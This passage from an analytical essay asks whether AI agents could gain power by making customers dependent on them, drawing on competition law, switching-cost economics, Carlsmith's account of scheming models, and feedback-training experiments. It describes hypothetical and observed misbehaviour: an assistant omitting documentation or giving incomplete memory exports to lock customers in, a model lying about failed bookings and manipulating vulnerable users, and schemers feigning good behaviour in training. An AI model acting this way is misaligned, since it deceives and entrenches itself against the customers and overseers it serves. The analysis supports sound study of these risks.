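|---|---|---|---|
| EU and US competition law | Lawful | Lawful without dominance | Lawful without dominance |
| German section 20 | Lawful | Unlawful only if the company is dependent and this hinders it unfairly | Same as for the closed format |
| EU Data Act | Lawful | Provider must export the customer's data, perhaps including the memory | Mere advice is probably lawful |
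| AI Act, Article 5 | Almost certainly lawful | Almost certainly lawful | Unlawful only if manipulative and seriously harmful |
| Digital Fairness Act (proposed) | Probably lawful | Probably lawful | Unlawful if the interface deceives or manipulates |

No rule in the table requires the assistant to teach. Most professionals have no general duty to make their clients independent of them. A law that imposed one on AI systems would have to specify how much explanation is enough, and many users don't want any. The contract is a better place for such a duty. If the company had written "deliver tests and documentation" into the agreement, the missing notes would be a breach, and it could claim the cost of having someone else produce them.

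The closed format is the easiest act to challenge under existing law, but mainly because the company is in the EU. An American company would have no general federal right to export its data and would have to show monopolisation, deception or a breach of contract. Under German section 20, the company would first have to prove that it had no reasonable alternative. If a contractor could reconstruct the module in three weeks, a court might well decide that the company had one.

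Whether the assistant may discourage a second supplier depends on what it tells the company. If two assistants would overwrite each other's changes, a warning is good advice. If the assistant invents the problem, the provider may have broken the EU's rules against misleading advertising, which protect businesses too. A selective answer, which is true but leaves out the other assistant's advantages, falls between these cases. The Digital Fairness Act would address one form of this for consumers. An agent that makes purchases would have to disclose its provider's conflicts of interest and get the consumer's confirmation before concluding a contract, even if the consumer had let it buy without asking. But the rule applies when the agent proposes a contract, so it would not cover an assistant that merely talked a user out of trying another one.

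### Companies answer for what models do

All these rules bind people and companies, and even hacking law is applied to someone behind the agent. In 2026, a US appeals court ruled in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity. It held, on the record before it, that the user who directs a shopping agent is the person who accesses Amazon's systems. The law firm William Fry sees a similar premise in the Digital Fairness Act, that an agent acting on a consumer's instructions acts for the consumer.

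A model that cultivates dependence for its own ends therefore faces no fine itself. The law can restrain it only if the prospect of liability leads its developer to train the behaviour out, test for it and monitor for it. A developer can be liable without having wanted the behaviour, because several of the rules depend on effects or foreseeable risk. The fines are also large enough for developers to take seriously. Under the Digital Fairness Act, a company with €20 billion in yearly turnover could be fined up to €1.2 billion. But a developer can train out only the behaviour it recognises, and no rule forbids the kind that is hardest to recognise.

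The proposals would partly improve this chain of responsibility. The Digital Fairness Act would let courts and authorities order companies to disclose evidence of how an online practice is designed and operates. It would also let a trader who is held liable claim against business partners whose conduct contributed, so the firm that trained the model could have to pay. The KIDS Act would do less. Roeingh notes that Article 14 doesn't expressly address training, although training can give a chatbot the agreeable, human-like manner that makes it feel like a friend.

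The legality premise therefore holds for a narrower set of acts than the argument for dependence requires. Failing to teach or document is lawful almost everywhere unless a contract requires otherwise, which is an advantage over acquiring resources for a model that can't lawfully earn anything for itself. That advantage disappears if the developer is seeking power, because the developer can earn money just as lawfully. It also shrinks as the agent moves from leaving things undone to actively making it harder for customers to leave. Lying about rivals is often illegal, and locking up a customer's data now conflicts with EU law. So does manipulating a vulnerable user if it is likely to cause serious harm. An agent that stayed within the law could still make itself hard to replace, but mostly by omission, and a customer can prevent much of that by contract.

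## Do rival providers and the freedom to leave limit the gains?

A company whose contract doesn't require documentation can still react once it realises how much it needs its assistant. According to Emerson, a dependent party has exactly four ways to restore the balance. It can come to need what the stronger party provides less, find other sources, join forces with others in its position, or get the stronger party to value something it can give in return.

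Emerson illustrates these responses with two playmates who depend on each other equally until one of them makes a new friend. The other child then starts saying yes more often. He may lose interest in playing together, although Emerson expects this mainly when the other responses are blocked. Or he may look for new friends himself, just as home builders who all borrow from one loan agent would welcome a second lender. Similarly, the company in the running example could do without new payment features for a while or try another assistant.

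Weaker parties can join forces to deprive the stronger one of its alternatives. Emerson sees trade unions this way, and a group of companies could likewise agree to buy only assistants that store project memory in a shared format. The last response is usually to grant the stronger party status, such as prestige, and the giver gives up little by doing so. A company might become a showcase customer whose name helps its provider win other customers. The provider would then depend somewhat on the company, but a model with its own goals would not, unless it also gained from the publicity.

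Emerson distinguishes all four from what he calls cost reduction, where the weaker party changes its values so that giving in hurts less. If the company decides it doesn't much care who can read its customer database, it no longer minds granting the assistant access. But it still depends on the assistant just as much, and the next demand may be harder to accept. An agent seeking influence would prefer this response to any of the four.

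The critics' reply relies mostly on customers finding other sources. How much this helps customers depends on whether they need one particular assistant or AI in general.

### Who collects the gain from general dependence?

Suppose a provider can make people less able to work without AI, for example by removing the teaching features from its assistant. The provider would lose 30 in goodwill, and the combined income of all AI providers would rise by 100. If the extra income is split according to market share, the provider receives only its own part.

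| Market share | Provider's gain | Gain after the cost of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 70 |
| One half | 50 | 20 |
| One third | 33 | 3 |
| One quarter | 25 | −5 |
| One tenth | 10 | −20 |

A provider with a third of the market barely profits, and one with a quarter loses money. But if four equal providers all did it, and each act added another 100, each provider would gain 100 and pay 30, for a net gain of 70. A provider that left the other three to pay, however, would gain 75.

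Coordination would remove this obstacle. If the four providers could make a binding agreement, they would go ahead with any such act that cost less than 100. A dominant provider needs no agreement because it already collects most of the gain. Copies of a single model wouldn't need one either if they shared a goal, because each copy would count the others' gains. The relevant share would then be the model's, which can be larger than any one seller's if several companies build products on it.

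The actual market is fairly concentrated. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) gives second-hand figures for companies' spending on language models in 2025, with 40% going to Anthropic, 27% to OpenAI and 21% to Google. At those shares, the imaginary act would be profitable for the largest provider but not for the other two. We therefore can't assume that rivalry makes it unprofitable for everyone, though this is no evidence that any provider does this.

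The calculation also assumes that the act costs the provider something. Skill loss that is a by-product of ordinary help may cost it nothing, and then even a provider with a tenth of the market gains. The gain may also not be proportional to market share, because a programmer who forgets how to debug while using one assistant will probably keep using it, at least for a while. If 60% of the extra business stays with the provider that caused the skill loss, that provider gains 60, however small its original share.

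The gains also depend on a model's goals. Providers have to divide income among themselves, but they can all benefit fully from some other advantages of general dependence on AI. If a model wanted society to be unable to switch AI systems off, it would get the full benefit of any act that made switching them off harder, including acts by its competitors. Few goals are like this, and a model that wants to finish a particular project, or to keep itself running, gains little when a rival becomes indispensable.

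### Early discounts and later overcharges

Specific dependence, which benefits an agent but not its rivals, needs a different argument. Economists have studied it as switching costs. Farrell and Klemperer (2006) survey the theory in *Coordination and Lock-In*, the draft of a handbook chapter published in 2007.

Their simplest model has two periods and several identical sellers who can't commit to future prices. Suppose a company is buying a coding assistant that costs 50 a year to provide, and switching providers in the second year would cost the company 20. A rival can't profitably charge less than 50 that year, so the current provider can charge just under 70 without losing the company. In the first year, the providers all expect whoever wins the company to earn 20 above cost later, so they bid the first price down to 30.

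| | First year | Second year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No switching cost | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Switching cost of 20 | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The provider makes no profit over the two years, and the company pays the same total as before. The company gets the discount even if it doesn't foresee the second-year price, because providers compete for its future business.

Rivals also limit the later price when the relationship can last for many years. Suppose each customer has a 90% chance of still needing the service next year, and providers value next year's profit at 90% of this year's. A provider then values next year's profit from a customer at 81% of the same profit this year. New customers pay 50 − 0.81 × 20 = 33.8, and existing ones pay 20 more, or 53.8. An existing customer pays only 3.8 above cost because any rival would offer it a price 16.2 below cost to switch.

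So the provider may earn nothing from lock-in. But the company is still locked in, which matters if the agent wants influence rather than money. In the two-year example, the company will put up with anything that costs it less than 20 rather than leave. Farrell and Klemperer note that sellers can exploit captive customers through low quality as easily as through high prices. An agent could use the same tolerance to get access to a database, or to pursue its own aims while working a little worse.

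The provider and the agent would then be competing for the same 20. If the provider already charges 70, the company will leave as soon as the agent's behaviour costs it anything more. If the agent's misconduct costs the company 8, the provider can charge only 62. It gave the company a discount of 20 and recovers only 12, so it loses 8. Competition therefore gives providers a reason to find and remove this behaviour, because it stops them from recovering discounts they have already given. If a provider charges less than 70, perhaps to keep its prices simple, the agent's behaviour can cost the company up to the difference without making it leave.

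### When rivals don't compete the profit away

In most richer models, switching costs raise sellers' profits, although Farrell and Klemperer knew of no convincing evidence for this outside the laboratory. One reason is that sellers with many captive customers would rather charge them more than compete for new ones. Smaller rivals can then also charge more, because they only have to undercut a high price.

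Customers' expectations can have the same effect. A company that will probably stay with whichever assistant it picks cares about next year's price as well as this year's. A discount is less attractive if the company suspects it will soon end, so providers have less reason to offer one. Switching costs make competition fiercer only when customers expect price cuts to last longer than their own preferences.

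The gains also depend on the number of rivals. In a model by the economist Yongmin Chen, two sellers charge new and existing customers different prices, and customers differ in how hard they find it to switch. A customer who leaves one seller has only the other to go to, so both make a profit. Curtis Taylor extended the model and found that with three or more sellers, at least two are always bidding for anyone willing to leave. Sellers still earn something on existing customers, but they give up all of it beforehand through the low prices they offer to win those customers.

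Early discounts also have a limit. If the switching cost were 60 instead of 20, the first-year price in the two-year example would have to be −10, so the provider would be paying people to sign up, and many of them would never intend to stay. Providers may instead spend the expected profit on advertising, which leaves them no richer but doesn't compensate the customers they later overcharge.

In these models, large sellers usually concentrate on their captive customers, so small ones win most of the new business and gradually catch up. Farrell and Klemperer warn that economies of scale can reverse this. If the largest seller also has the lowest costs, it may undercut its rivals and end up with the whole market. This exception could well apply to AI providers, because they can spread the large fixed costs of training AI systems over more customers as they grow.

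### Why an honest rival may not win

A rival provider could also expose hidden traps by advertising that its own assistant documents everything and warning companies about assistants that don't. But in 2006, the economists Gabaix and Laibson showed in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* why competition may not expose such traps, even if advertising is free.

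In their example, a hotel room costs $100 to supply, but the hotel advertises it for $80 and recovers the other $20 from guests who don't think about parking or telephone charges when they book. Similarly, a provider might sell a coding assistant that costs $100 to supply for $80, expecting to earn another $20 later from work that only its own assistant can do cheaply because nobody else has any notes. An honest rival that documents everything has to charge $100.

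Suppose the rival now warns the company about the trap. The company can then pay a contractor 10 to write notes during the work.

| The company | Pays in total with the trap | Pays in total with the honest rival |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't know about the trap | 80 + 20 = 100 | 100 |
| Knows and avoids it | 80 + 10 = 90 | 100 |

The warning saves the company 10 but brings the rival no business, since the company is better off staying with its current provider and avoiding the charge. Gabaix and Laibson call this the curse of debiasing. No provider has a reason to educate customers who will then take advantage of someone else's low price.

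This works only while enough customers are unaware. If only 40% were unaware, the first provider would have to charge 92 to cover its costs. An informed customer who stayed would then pay 102 in total and would do better with the honest rival. If everyone understood the problem, they would assume the worst of any provider that hid its terms, so providers would disclose them. Avoiding the trap also has to be cheap, because a company that would have to spend 30 on the contractor has no such reason to stay.

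Many customers are unaware of such costs. Gabaix and Laibson cite a finding that only 3% of printer owners said they knew the cost of printing when they bought their printer, although the ink costs ten times as much as the machine over its life. The cost of leaving an AI assistant is probably harder to estimate in advance than the price of ink, because it depends on what the assistant will have built by the time the customer leaves.

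In this model, informed customers avoid becoming dependent. An agent that cultivated dependence would gain influence mainly over customers who paid little attention, and the honest rival would have no commercial reason to help them.

### Demand for a second supplier

Customers who think ahead can refuse to buy a product unless they will have another supplier to turn to later. Farrell and Gallini (1988), in *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment*, analyse a monopolist whose customers must pay a setup cost before they can use its product. The customers know that the monopolist can raise its price once they have paid. If the setup cost is large, the monopolist can increase its profit by committing in advance to let a competitor enter the market later.

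Suppose an assistant is worth 50 a year to a company for two years, costs the provider 10 a year to supply, and requires the company to spend 70 on preparation. The company expects to pay the full 50 in the second year, when it will have no alternative, so it benefits only in the first year. That benefit is at most 50, which is less than the 70 it must spend, so it would refuse the assistant even if the first year were free. If the provider licenses a second supplier, competition will lower the second-year price to 10, leaving the company a benefit of 40 that year. The company would then pay up to 50 + 40 − 70 = 20 in the first year, and at that price the provider earns 10 after supply costs instead of nothing.

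If setup cost 30, the company would pay up to 20 in the first year even without a second supplier. The provider would earn 10 that year and 40 the next, the same total of 50 it could earn by licensing a competitor and charging 60 at the start. Farrell and Gallini likewise find that when setup costs are small, the monopolist can typically do as well without committing to a second supplier.

Buyers can also set up a second supplier themselves. Farrell and Klemperer point out that some switching costs come from learning, which has to be done only once. After a company's programmers have learned to use a second assistant, they can return to it at any time, so even a trial improves the company's bargaining position with the first assistant's provider. Other costs, such as moving a project's data, recur with every move. Farrell and Klemperer also cite work on buyers who commit to ignoring their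 switching costs when they compare bids, which forces the current supplier to price more competitively.

A second supplier protects the company only if it can replace the part that creates the dependence. If several cloud providers sell access to the same model, none of them can overcharge by much. But a model that omits notes would omit them whichever provider the company used.

Farrell and Gallini's result also requires customers to anticipate the problem, whereas Gabaix and Laibson's depends on customers who don't. A bank with a procurement department is more likely to anticipate it than the company with one programmer.

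### Companies that use several providers

Large companies keep several providers. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* reports that only 11% of enterprise teams changed their model provider in the past year, while 66% moved to a newer model from a provider they already had. It attributes this to companies often adding an AI lab but seldom replacing one with another.

A provider's share of spending can fall sharply even if few of its customers leave. OpenAI's share of companies' spending fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40%. Over two years, the average company's spending grew from about $4.5 million to $7 million. If both sets of figures described the same companies and years, the average company's payments to OpenAI would have fallen only from about $2.3 million to $1.9 million. Most of the drop in OpenAI's share would have come from new spending going to other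 providers.

The low rate of switching could mean that customers can't leave or that they don't want to. Farrell and Klemperer warn against taking little switching as evidence that competition doesn't restrain sellers, because the threat of leaving can keep prices down even if no one leaves.

A company with contracts at several labs may still depend on one of them for a particular project. For example, it may use three assistants but have a payment module that only one of them understands. To have a real alternative for that module, it would need to give another assistant regular work on it. Each additional provider also adds other work. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* mentions reviewing four suppliers' security and reconciling four incompatible billing systems.

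Open models, whose trained weights anyone can download and run, are an alternative that no provider can withdraw. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that they trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. With a lag that short, a provider can't get much leverage from its model's general ability, because customers could soon run a nearly equal model on their own machines. Even a shorter lag wouldn't reduce any leverage that comes from the project notes.

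Most companies would also have to rent an open model from a hosting service. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on competing hosts and found that the same model differed sharply in quality, speed and availability from one host to another. A higher price did not reliably indicate better answers. One deployment performed nearly normally on knowledge questions but failed badly at multi-step reasoning. A company that had checked its backup model with a few simple questions might find out only in an emergency that the model couldn't debug code.

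### Moving a user's history

A chatbot that learns a consumer's preferences builds up something similar to project memory. In March 2026 Anthropic promoted a way to bring such memories to Claude from other chatbots. The user pastes a prepared request into the old chatbot, which lists what it has stored about them. The user then pastes the list into Claude.

This reduces switching costs, but a provider has reason to make it easier for users to join without making it easier for them to leave. Farrell and Klemperer cite Gillette and its competitors, who tried to make blades that fitted one another's razors and razors that took only their own blades. Providers can't easily restrict the copying method in this way, because if a chatbot can describe its memory, users can copy that description into another.

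It does rely on the old chatbot to describe its memory fully. A model trying to keep its users could leave out whatever would be most useful to its successor, and the user would struggle to notice. An export of the stored data, which EU law now partly guarantees, avoids that problem. There is some evidence from phone numbers that such rights matter. When American companies could first keep their toll-free numbers after changing carriers, the largest carrier cut its prices substantially.

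In late February 2026, many people left one chatbot for another. OpenAI had just made an agreement with the US Defense Department, hours after the government broke with Anthropic, and critics called on people to give up ChatGPT. The analytics firm Sensor Tower recorded a 295% one-day rise in US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app. Anthropic's Claude reached the top of Apple's US chart of free apps.

Consumers can evidently change chatbots within a day when they care enough. But removing an app takes a few seconds, and someone who does it may still use the service. A large percentage rise in removals can also involve only a small share of users. Those who left were probably the least dependent. They were reacting to a public decision by the company, so we can learn little from the episode about people who would want to leave because they had come to need ChatGPT too much.

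### Two forced separations

The government's break with Anthropic is a better test of how hard it is to leave a provider, because the customer had decided to leave. The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the government ordered its agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and gave the Defense Department up to six months to do so.

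One of the world's richest customers still expected to need months to switch, even though other AI companies were eager to replace Anthropic. This suggests high switching costs, though the expected time may have as much to do with government procurement and the approval of software for classified networks as with Claude. American agencies had similar difficulties long before AI. A study that Farrell and Klemperer cite found that in the 1970s they tended to buy mainframe computers from their existing supplier, even after accounting for other reasons to choose it. Anthropic also challenged the government's measures in court, so the time the separation actually took reflects more than technical difficulty.

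The dispute doesn't show a model gaining power either, because a company set the limits, and did so openly. The customer decided to leave, despite the drawbacks, rather than accept those limits. In Emerson's terms, the department's dependence gave Anthropic some power, but not enough to overcome the department's resistance.

In the second case, the provider decided to leave. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* describes OpenAI's plan to end Cursor's access to its models on 12 November 2026. Cursor is a coding tool that lets programmers choose among models from several labs. Elon Musk's SpaceX had bought it in August, and OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of use.

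Losing access to OpenAI's models posed little threat to Cursor. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, said that the models served about 5% of its user traffic, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Truell had an interest in playing down the loss, but Anthropic also promised to keep adding computing power for Claude in Cursor. The article also reports that programmers could probably keep using OpenAI's models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly or going through a cloud service such as Microsoft Azure.

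Cursor limited its dependence on any one lab by letting users switch models. Users' accumulated work stays in Cursor and in their own files, where the next model can read it. This makes customers less dependent on any one model, but it may make them more dependent on Cursor. A company worried about dependence would have to ask the same questions about the tool as about the model.

The two cases fit the theory reasonably well. Leaving was hard for a customer that had built one provider's model into systems where replacements needed approval, and easy for a company that used several models every day. Nobody has claimed that Claude or OpenAI's models deliberately made themselves hard to replace in these cases, so we can't use either case to learn about agents that do.

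### Dependence that competition produces

All these alternatives are also AI systems. A company that moves from ChatGPT to Claude, or to an open model on its own machines, depends less on OpenAI but just as much on AI. Competition may even make general dependence on AI grow faster, as Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025).

Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed people. Employers need workers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have to offer them something. If AI can do this work better or more cheaply, a company that keeps using people will lose business to one that doesn't, and a government that holds back may fall behind others. Kulveit and colleagues think people could permanently lose most of their influence this way, even if each company and government has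 good reasons for its decision and no AI system seeks power.

In Emerson's equation, workers' power over their employer equals the employer's dependence on them. That dependence falls when the employer can use AI to do the work instead. The workers still need an income, so the advantage shifts to the employer even if the workers never use AI themselves. The institutions can also affect one another. For example, a state that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies has less reason to listen to citizens who want limits on AI.

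Having to share the benefits with rivals discourages a small provider from deliberately weakening people's skills, but it also discourages companies from maintaining those skills. Suppose it costs a software company 30 to train a junior programmer, and having one more person who can work without AI is worth 100 to the industry. Because programmers change jobs, a company with a quarter of the industry's jobs can expect to get back only 25. It won't pay for the training, although the industry would gain 70.

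AI providers are under similar pressure. If most users prefer a finished answer to a hint, a provider that tries to keep them independent by teaching them will lose them to one that simply answers. Rivals protect customers against specific dependence by serving them better, but better service often leads people to stop doing the work themselves.

The argument is a forecast based mostly on theory, and it assumes that AI will replace people in most kinds of work rather than just make them more productive. People would still have some power that doesn't come from their labour, since they own companies and vote. Kulveit and colleagues answer that these rights depend on institutions that might change once they no longer need people's cooperation. But the process would be gradual and partly visible, so governments could respond. They could, for example, pay for training that no single company has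 reason to fund, or require hospitals or power grid operators to practise working without AI.

Freedom to change providers would do little to stop people from coming to need AI in general. An agent that wanted this to happen would have no reason to put any resources into it, since competing companies might make it happen anyway.

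## Does it need a longer planning horizon than training provides?

Competition can make people dependent on AI in general without any agent planning for it. But an assistant that tries to make a company dependent on it in particular may have to put in effort months before it benefits, and critics doubt that training rewards planning that far ahead.

How much the wait matters depends on the agent's discount factor γ, the weight it gives to the next period compared with the present one. Suppose dependence brings the agent a gain of g in every period, starting after a delay of d periods. Together, those gains have a present value of

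γ^d × g/(1 − γ)

The table uses a delay of 20 periods. Its last row describes an agent that gives full weight to every period of a 20-period episode and ignores everything afterwards.

| Agent's objective | Gain starts at once | Gain starts after 20 periods | How many times larger the delayed gain must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | 10g | 1.2g | 8.2 |
| γ = 0.99 | 100g | 82g | 1.2 |
| 20-period episode, no discounting | 20g | 0 | No gain is large enough |

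With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent would prefer a resource that yields reward immediately unless dependence yielded more than eight times as much per period. With a discount factor of 0.99, dependence would need to yield only about a fifth more. Dependence is worth nothing to the agent if the episode ends before the reward from it starts.

Resources, like dependence, often benefit an agent only later. Money is useful only when the agent spends it, so an agent whose objective ends today has no use for money or dependent customers next year. A short horizon therefore counts against most ways of seeking power. It counts against dependence more than the others only to the extent that dependence takes longer to become useful.

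The discount factor also limits only how much an agent will give up to make others depend on it. If building a closed file format takes the assistant 5g of effort, the format is worth building at a discount factor of 0.99 but not at 0.9. Leaving out the project notes saves effort, so even an agent that cares only about the present task would do it unless someone checks for the notes.

### Where an episode ends

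Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it act and making the actions that earn more reward more likely. In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might behave well in training to gain power later, Carlsmith (2023) distinguishes two meanings of "episode". Developers often use the word for a natural unit such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. Carlsmith's "incentivised episode" is the period after an action during which its consequences can affect how training changes the model. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, this episode can't be longer than six months, and it may be far shorter.

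Suppose a developer trains the coding assistant on separate tasks, each of which ends when a set of tests has run on the code. The reward doesn't depend on whether another programmer can maintain that code next year, so training encourages the assistant neither to make the company dependent on it nor to write notes.

A model doesn't necessarily learn to care about later episodes, even when its actions affect them. In Carlsmith's example, each day is an episode, and the agent can either take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. Giving would earn far more over the whole of training, but today's agent earns one point more by taking, whatever yesterday's agent did. Standard policy-gradient methods compare actions only by the reward within the same episode, so they teach the agent to take. Other training methods can behave differently, and Carlsmith warns that a developer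 who has simply decided to call a day an episode may be wrong about what training rewards.

### Goals that outlast the episode

A model can also learn a goal with a longer time horizon than its training rewarded. Evolution has been running for only a few billion years, yet some people try to influence what will happen a trillion years from now. Similarly, if a developer rewards a model for collecting gold coins within ten minutes, the model might learn to pursue coins within ten minutes or coins over all time. Both goals earn the same reward as long as the model never has to choose between coins now and coins later.

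Carlsmith thinks such goals could arise simply because goals don't come with time limits. A model that wants to solve a maths problem in the five minutes it has been given may still want it solved after they are up. By the same reasoning, an assistant that had come to value its users' reliance might keep valuing it after a conversation ended.

But training penalises a distant goal whenever pursuing it reduces reward now. If the maths model spends its five minutes writing an open letter urging the world to solve the problem this century, it scores nothing. Developers can also look for such goals, for example by offering the model fewer coins now in return for more later and training it to refuse. This works less well once the model understands that it is in training, because it may then refuse the trade to preserve its goal for later.

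Carlsmith calls a model that performs well in training in order to gain power later a schemer. If developers used basic methods and varied, long, real-world tasks to train a goal-directed model somewhat better than humans, he personally estimates about a 25% chance that it would be a schemer. He thinks training on shorter tasks might reduce the risk. A schemer would have the patience to cultivate dependence, but an argument for convergence that relies on this patience would apply mainly to schemers.

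Developers may also want their models to have long-term goals. A company that buys an agent to raise next year's profit can't train it on thousands of year-long episodes. As Carlsmith points out, it could instead have someone judge each day whether the agent's actions are likely to raise next year's profit, and reward the agent accordingly. The agent might only learn to impress the judge. But if the method worked, the agent would aim at next year's profit even though its training included no results from that year. It would then have an ordinary business reason to make customers dependent, and the judge might well approve of its doing so.

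### Long tasks and distant objectives

AI systems can now complete much longer tasks than they could a few years ago. The research organisation METR measures this with a "time horizon", the length of task it estimates an AI agent can complete half the time. It bases task length on how long human experts take, and has timed them on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software. On METR's original tasks, GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure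 longer horizons.

These figures describe how difficult a task a model can complete, and METR cautions that they don't show how long an agent can work on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The figures also don't measure how far into the future an agent's objective extends. A chess program can calculate twenty moves ahead even though its objective covers only the current game, and a model could finish a 16-hour programming task with an objective that covers nothing after the task ends. METR's tasks are also self-contained, so none of them involves a customer who might come back a month later needing help.

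There may still be an indirect connection, because developers have reason to train models on longer episodes to make them good at long tasks. Carlsmith suspects that a model trained on month-long episodes would be somewhat more likely to develop goals that go beyond the month, because it would already be used to thinking about distant consequences. He calls parts of this reasoning speculative. Developers publish little about the length of their training episodes. Length in calendar time could also be misleading, since a simulated business can fit a year of dealings with customers into a single episode.

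### Approval within one conversation

An AI agent would not need to plan far ahead if behaviour that pleases users today also made them dependent later. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how much harmful behaviour a model can learn from immediate approval alone. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training. Another language model played the users and gave each reply a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers then trained Llama on the replies with especially good or bad ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process. Each conversation lasted only one or two replies.

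In one setting, the user asked the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to ask whether they really wanted to travel given the weather. In another, users said they wanted to take drugs, steal or become violent, and liked replies that encouraged them. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot learned to give such replies.

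Most real users would not reward such replies, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a small share of users described as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the rest as independent. Even when only 2% were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged only them, and gave everyone else sensible advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language were no worse than before training. The chatbot learned similar behaviour when the descriptions no longer mentioned gullibility.

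The countermeasures only partly worked. Mixing in ordinary safety training did little, even when it made up 75% of the data. When another model filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but talked users out of booking more often, which was harder for the filter to detect.

These experiments show that a model can learn to manipulate people without planning beyond the next reply or two. They don't show a model making anyone dependent, because the vulnerable users were dependent from the start. The users were also simulated, and the largest model tested had 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps, but the training was unstable and did not significantly increase harm. The study therefore doesn't establish whether training over longer horizons would teach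 models to manipulate people over longer periods.

The best later evidence comes from a real product, OpenAI's GPT-4o. OpenAI withdrew a flattering update to the model in April 2025, and its staff looked for the cause. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that the training had given too much weight to conversations that users liked. As in the simulations, the model had learned from users' approval to please people in a way that its developer didn't want. Claude's users also gave above-average ratings to conversations that might distort their judgment.

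Training on user approval would be more likely to produce general dependence than specific dependence, because users who prefer finished answers to hints will train the model to give finished answers. Missing notes hardly affect ratings. A company that has just received a working payment module is satisfied with or without notes, so training on its approval would do little to encourage or discourage writing them.

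### Selection without foresight

If a developer repeatedly copies the systems that score best, the surviving systems can behave as if they were planning ahead even though none of them is. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrated this with a simple game. In each round an agent either cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on that choice and its choice in the previous round.

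| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always raises an agent's reward by half a point in the current round but lowers it by a full point in the next. An agent that always defects therefore gets −1/2 per round, compared with 0 for one that always cooperates. The researchers set the agents' discount factor to zero, so each learned only from its reward in the current round. Trained on their own, the agents learned to defect almost every time.

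The researchers then trained many agents in parallel and added selection. After a fixed number of rounds, they compared the agents' latest rewards, replaced the worst 20% with copies of agents from the best 20%, and slightly changed every agent's learning speed. Each agent's training still favoured defection, but agents that had happened to cooperate in the previous round started from a better position, so they tended to score higher and get copied. Large populations often ended up cooperating, especially when selection was frequent. Their agents gave up reward now for more reward later, although no agent's objective counted the later reward.

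Selection had this effect even when the researchers applied it after every round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that this happens because an agent's past behaviour resembles its present behaviour. An agent that tends to cooperate now probably cooperated last time too, so it is already receiving the benefit when the agents are compared. Agents trained with Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of what each action earns, sometimes made the same mistake without any selection. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time, because its estimates for cooperation came mostly from rounds that followed cooperation.

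The paper also applies selection to a simulated news service. At each step, the simulation picks a visitor, and loyal types of reader are more likely to appear. A small neural network predicts what the visitor will click on, and the service uses that prediction to choose the top article. Readers interested in that article's topic become more loyal, and the others become less loyal. Seeing an article also always increases a reader's interest in its topic. The network's accuracy can therefore improve because it gets better at predicting clicks, or because it ends up with readers who are easier to predict.

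With selection among 20 networks, accuracy rose faster, but the mix of readers and their interests also changed faster, and their interests changed more overall. Networks under selection had changed their readers more than equally accurate networks without it when they predicted over 60% of clicks correctly, but less at lower accuracy. Krueger and colleagues built the influence on readers into the simulation, so the experiment shows that selection can strengthen such an influence when it exists, but not that real news services have it.

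Selection could favour dependence in the same way. Suppose two versions of the coding assistant happen to differ in how often they write notes. After a month, their customers are equally satisfied, and a provider comparing renewals would find no difference. After a year, customers with fewer notes have renewed more often because leaving is harder for them, so the provider would keep the version that writes fewer notes. The outcome depends on how long the provider waits before comparing renewals, whatever the model's own planning horizon. Providers that update their models every few months can rarely wait a year.

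A short comparison can still reward dependence if each version serves customers it has already changed, as in the simple game. A provider that compares this month's renewals among each version's long-standing customers would favour the version that had made more of them dependent over the past year. The provider could avoid this by testing both versions on customers newly assigned to them at random.

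Carlsmith expects this kind of selection to be much weaker than each model's training, depending on the details. Training adjusts a model's weights over many steps, while a provider choosing among a handful of finished versions can only select from their existing differences. This makes selection more likely to preserve a simple habit, such as skipping notes, than to build a complicated strategy.

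### Systems rewarded for bringing people back

Some developers do reward what happens after a session ends. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes how Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, has used reinforcement learning to bring its users back sooner. Each time a user requests videos, models predict how the user will respond to each candidate, for example by watching to the end or leaving a comment. The system trained with reinforcement learning sets eight weights that combine these predictions into a ranking, and the app shows the top six videos. This system is trained mainly to minimize the time between visits, added up over all future visits.

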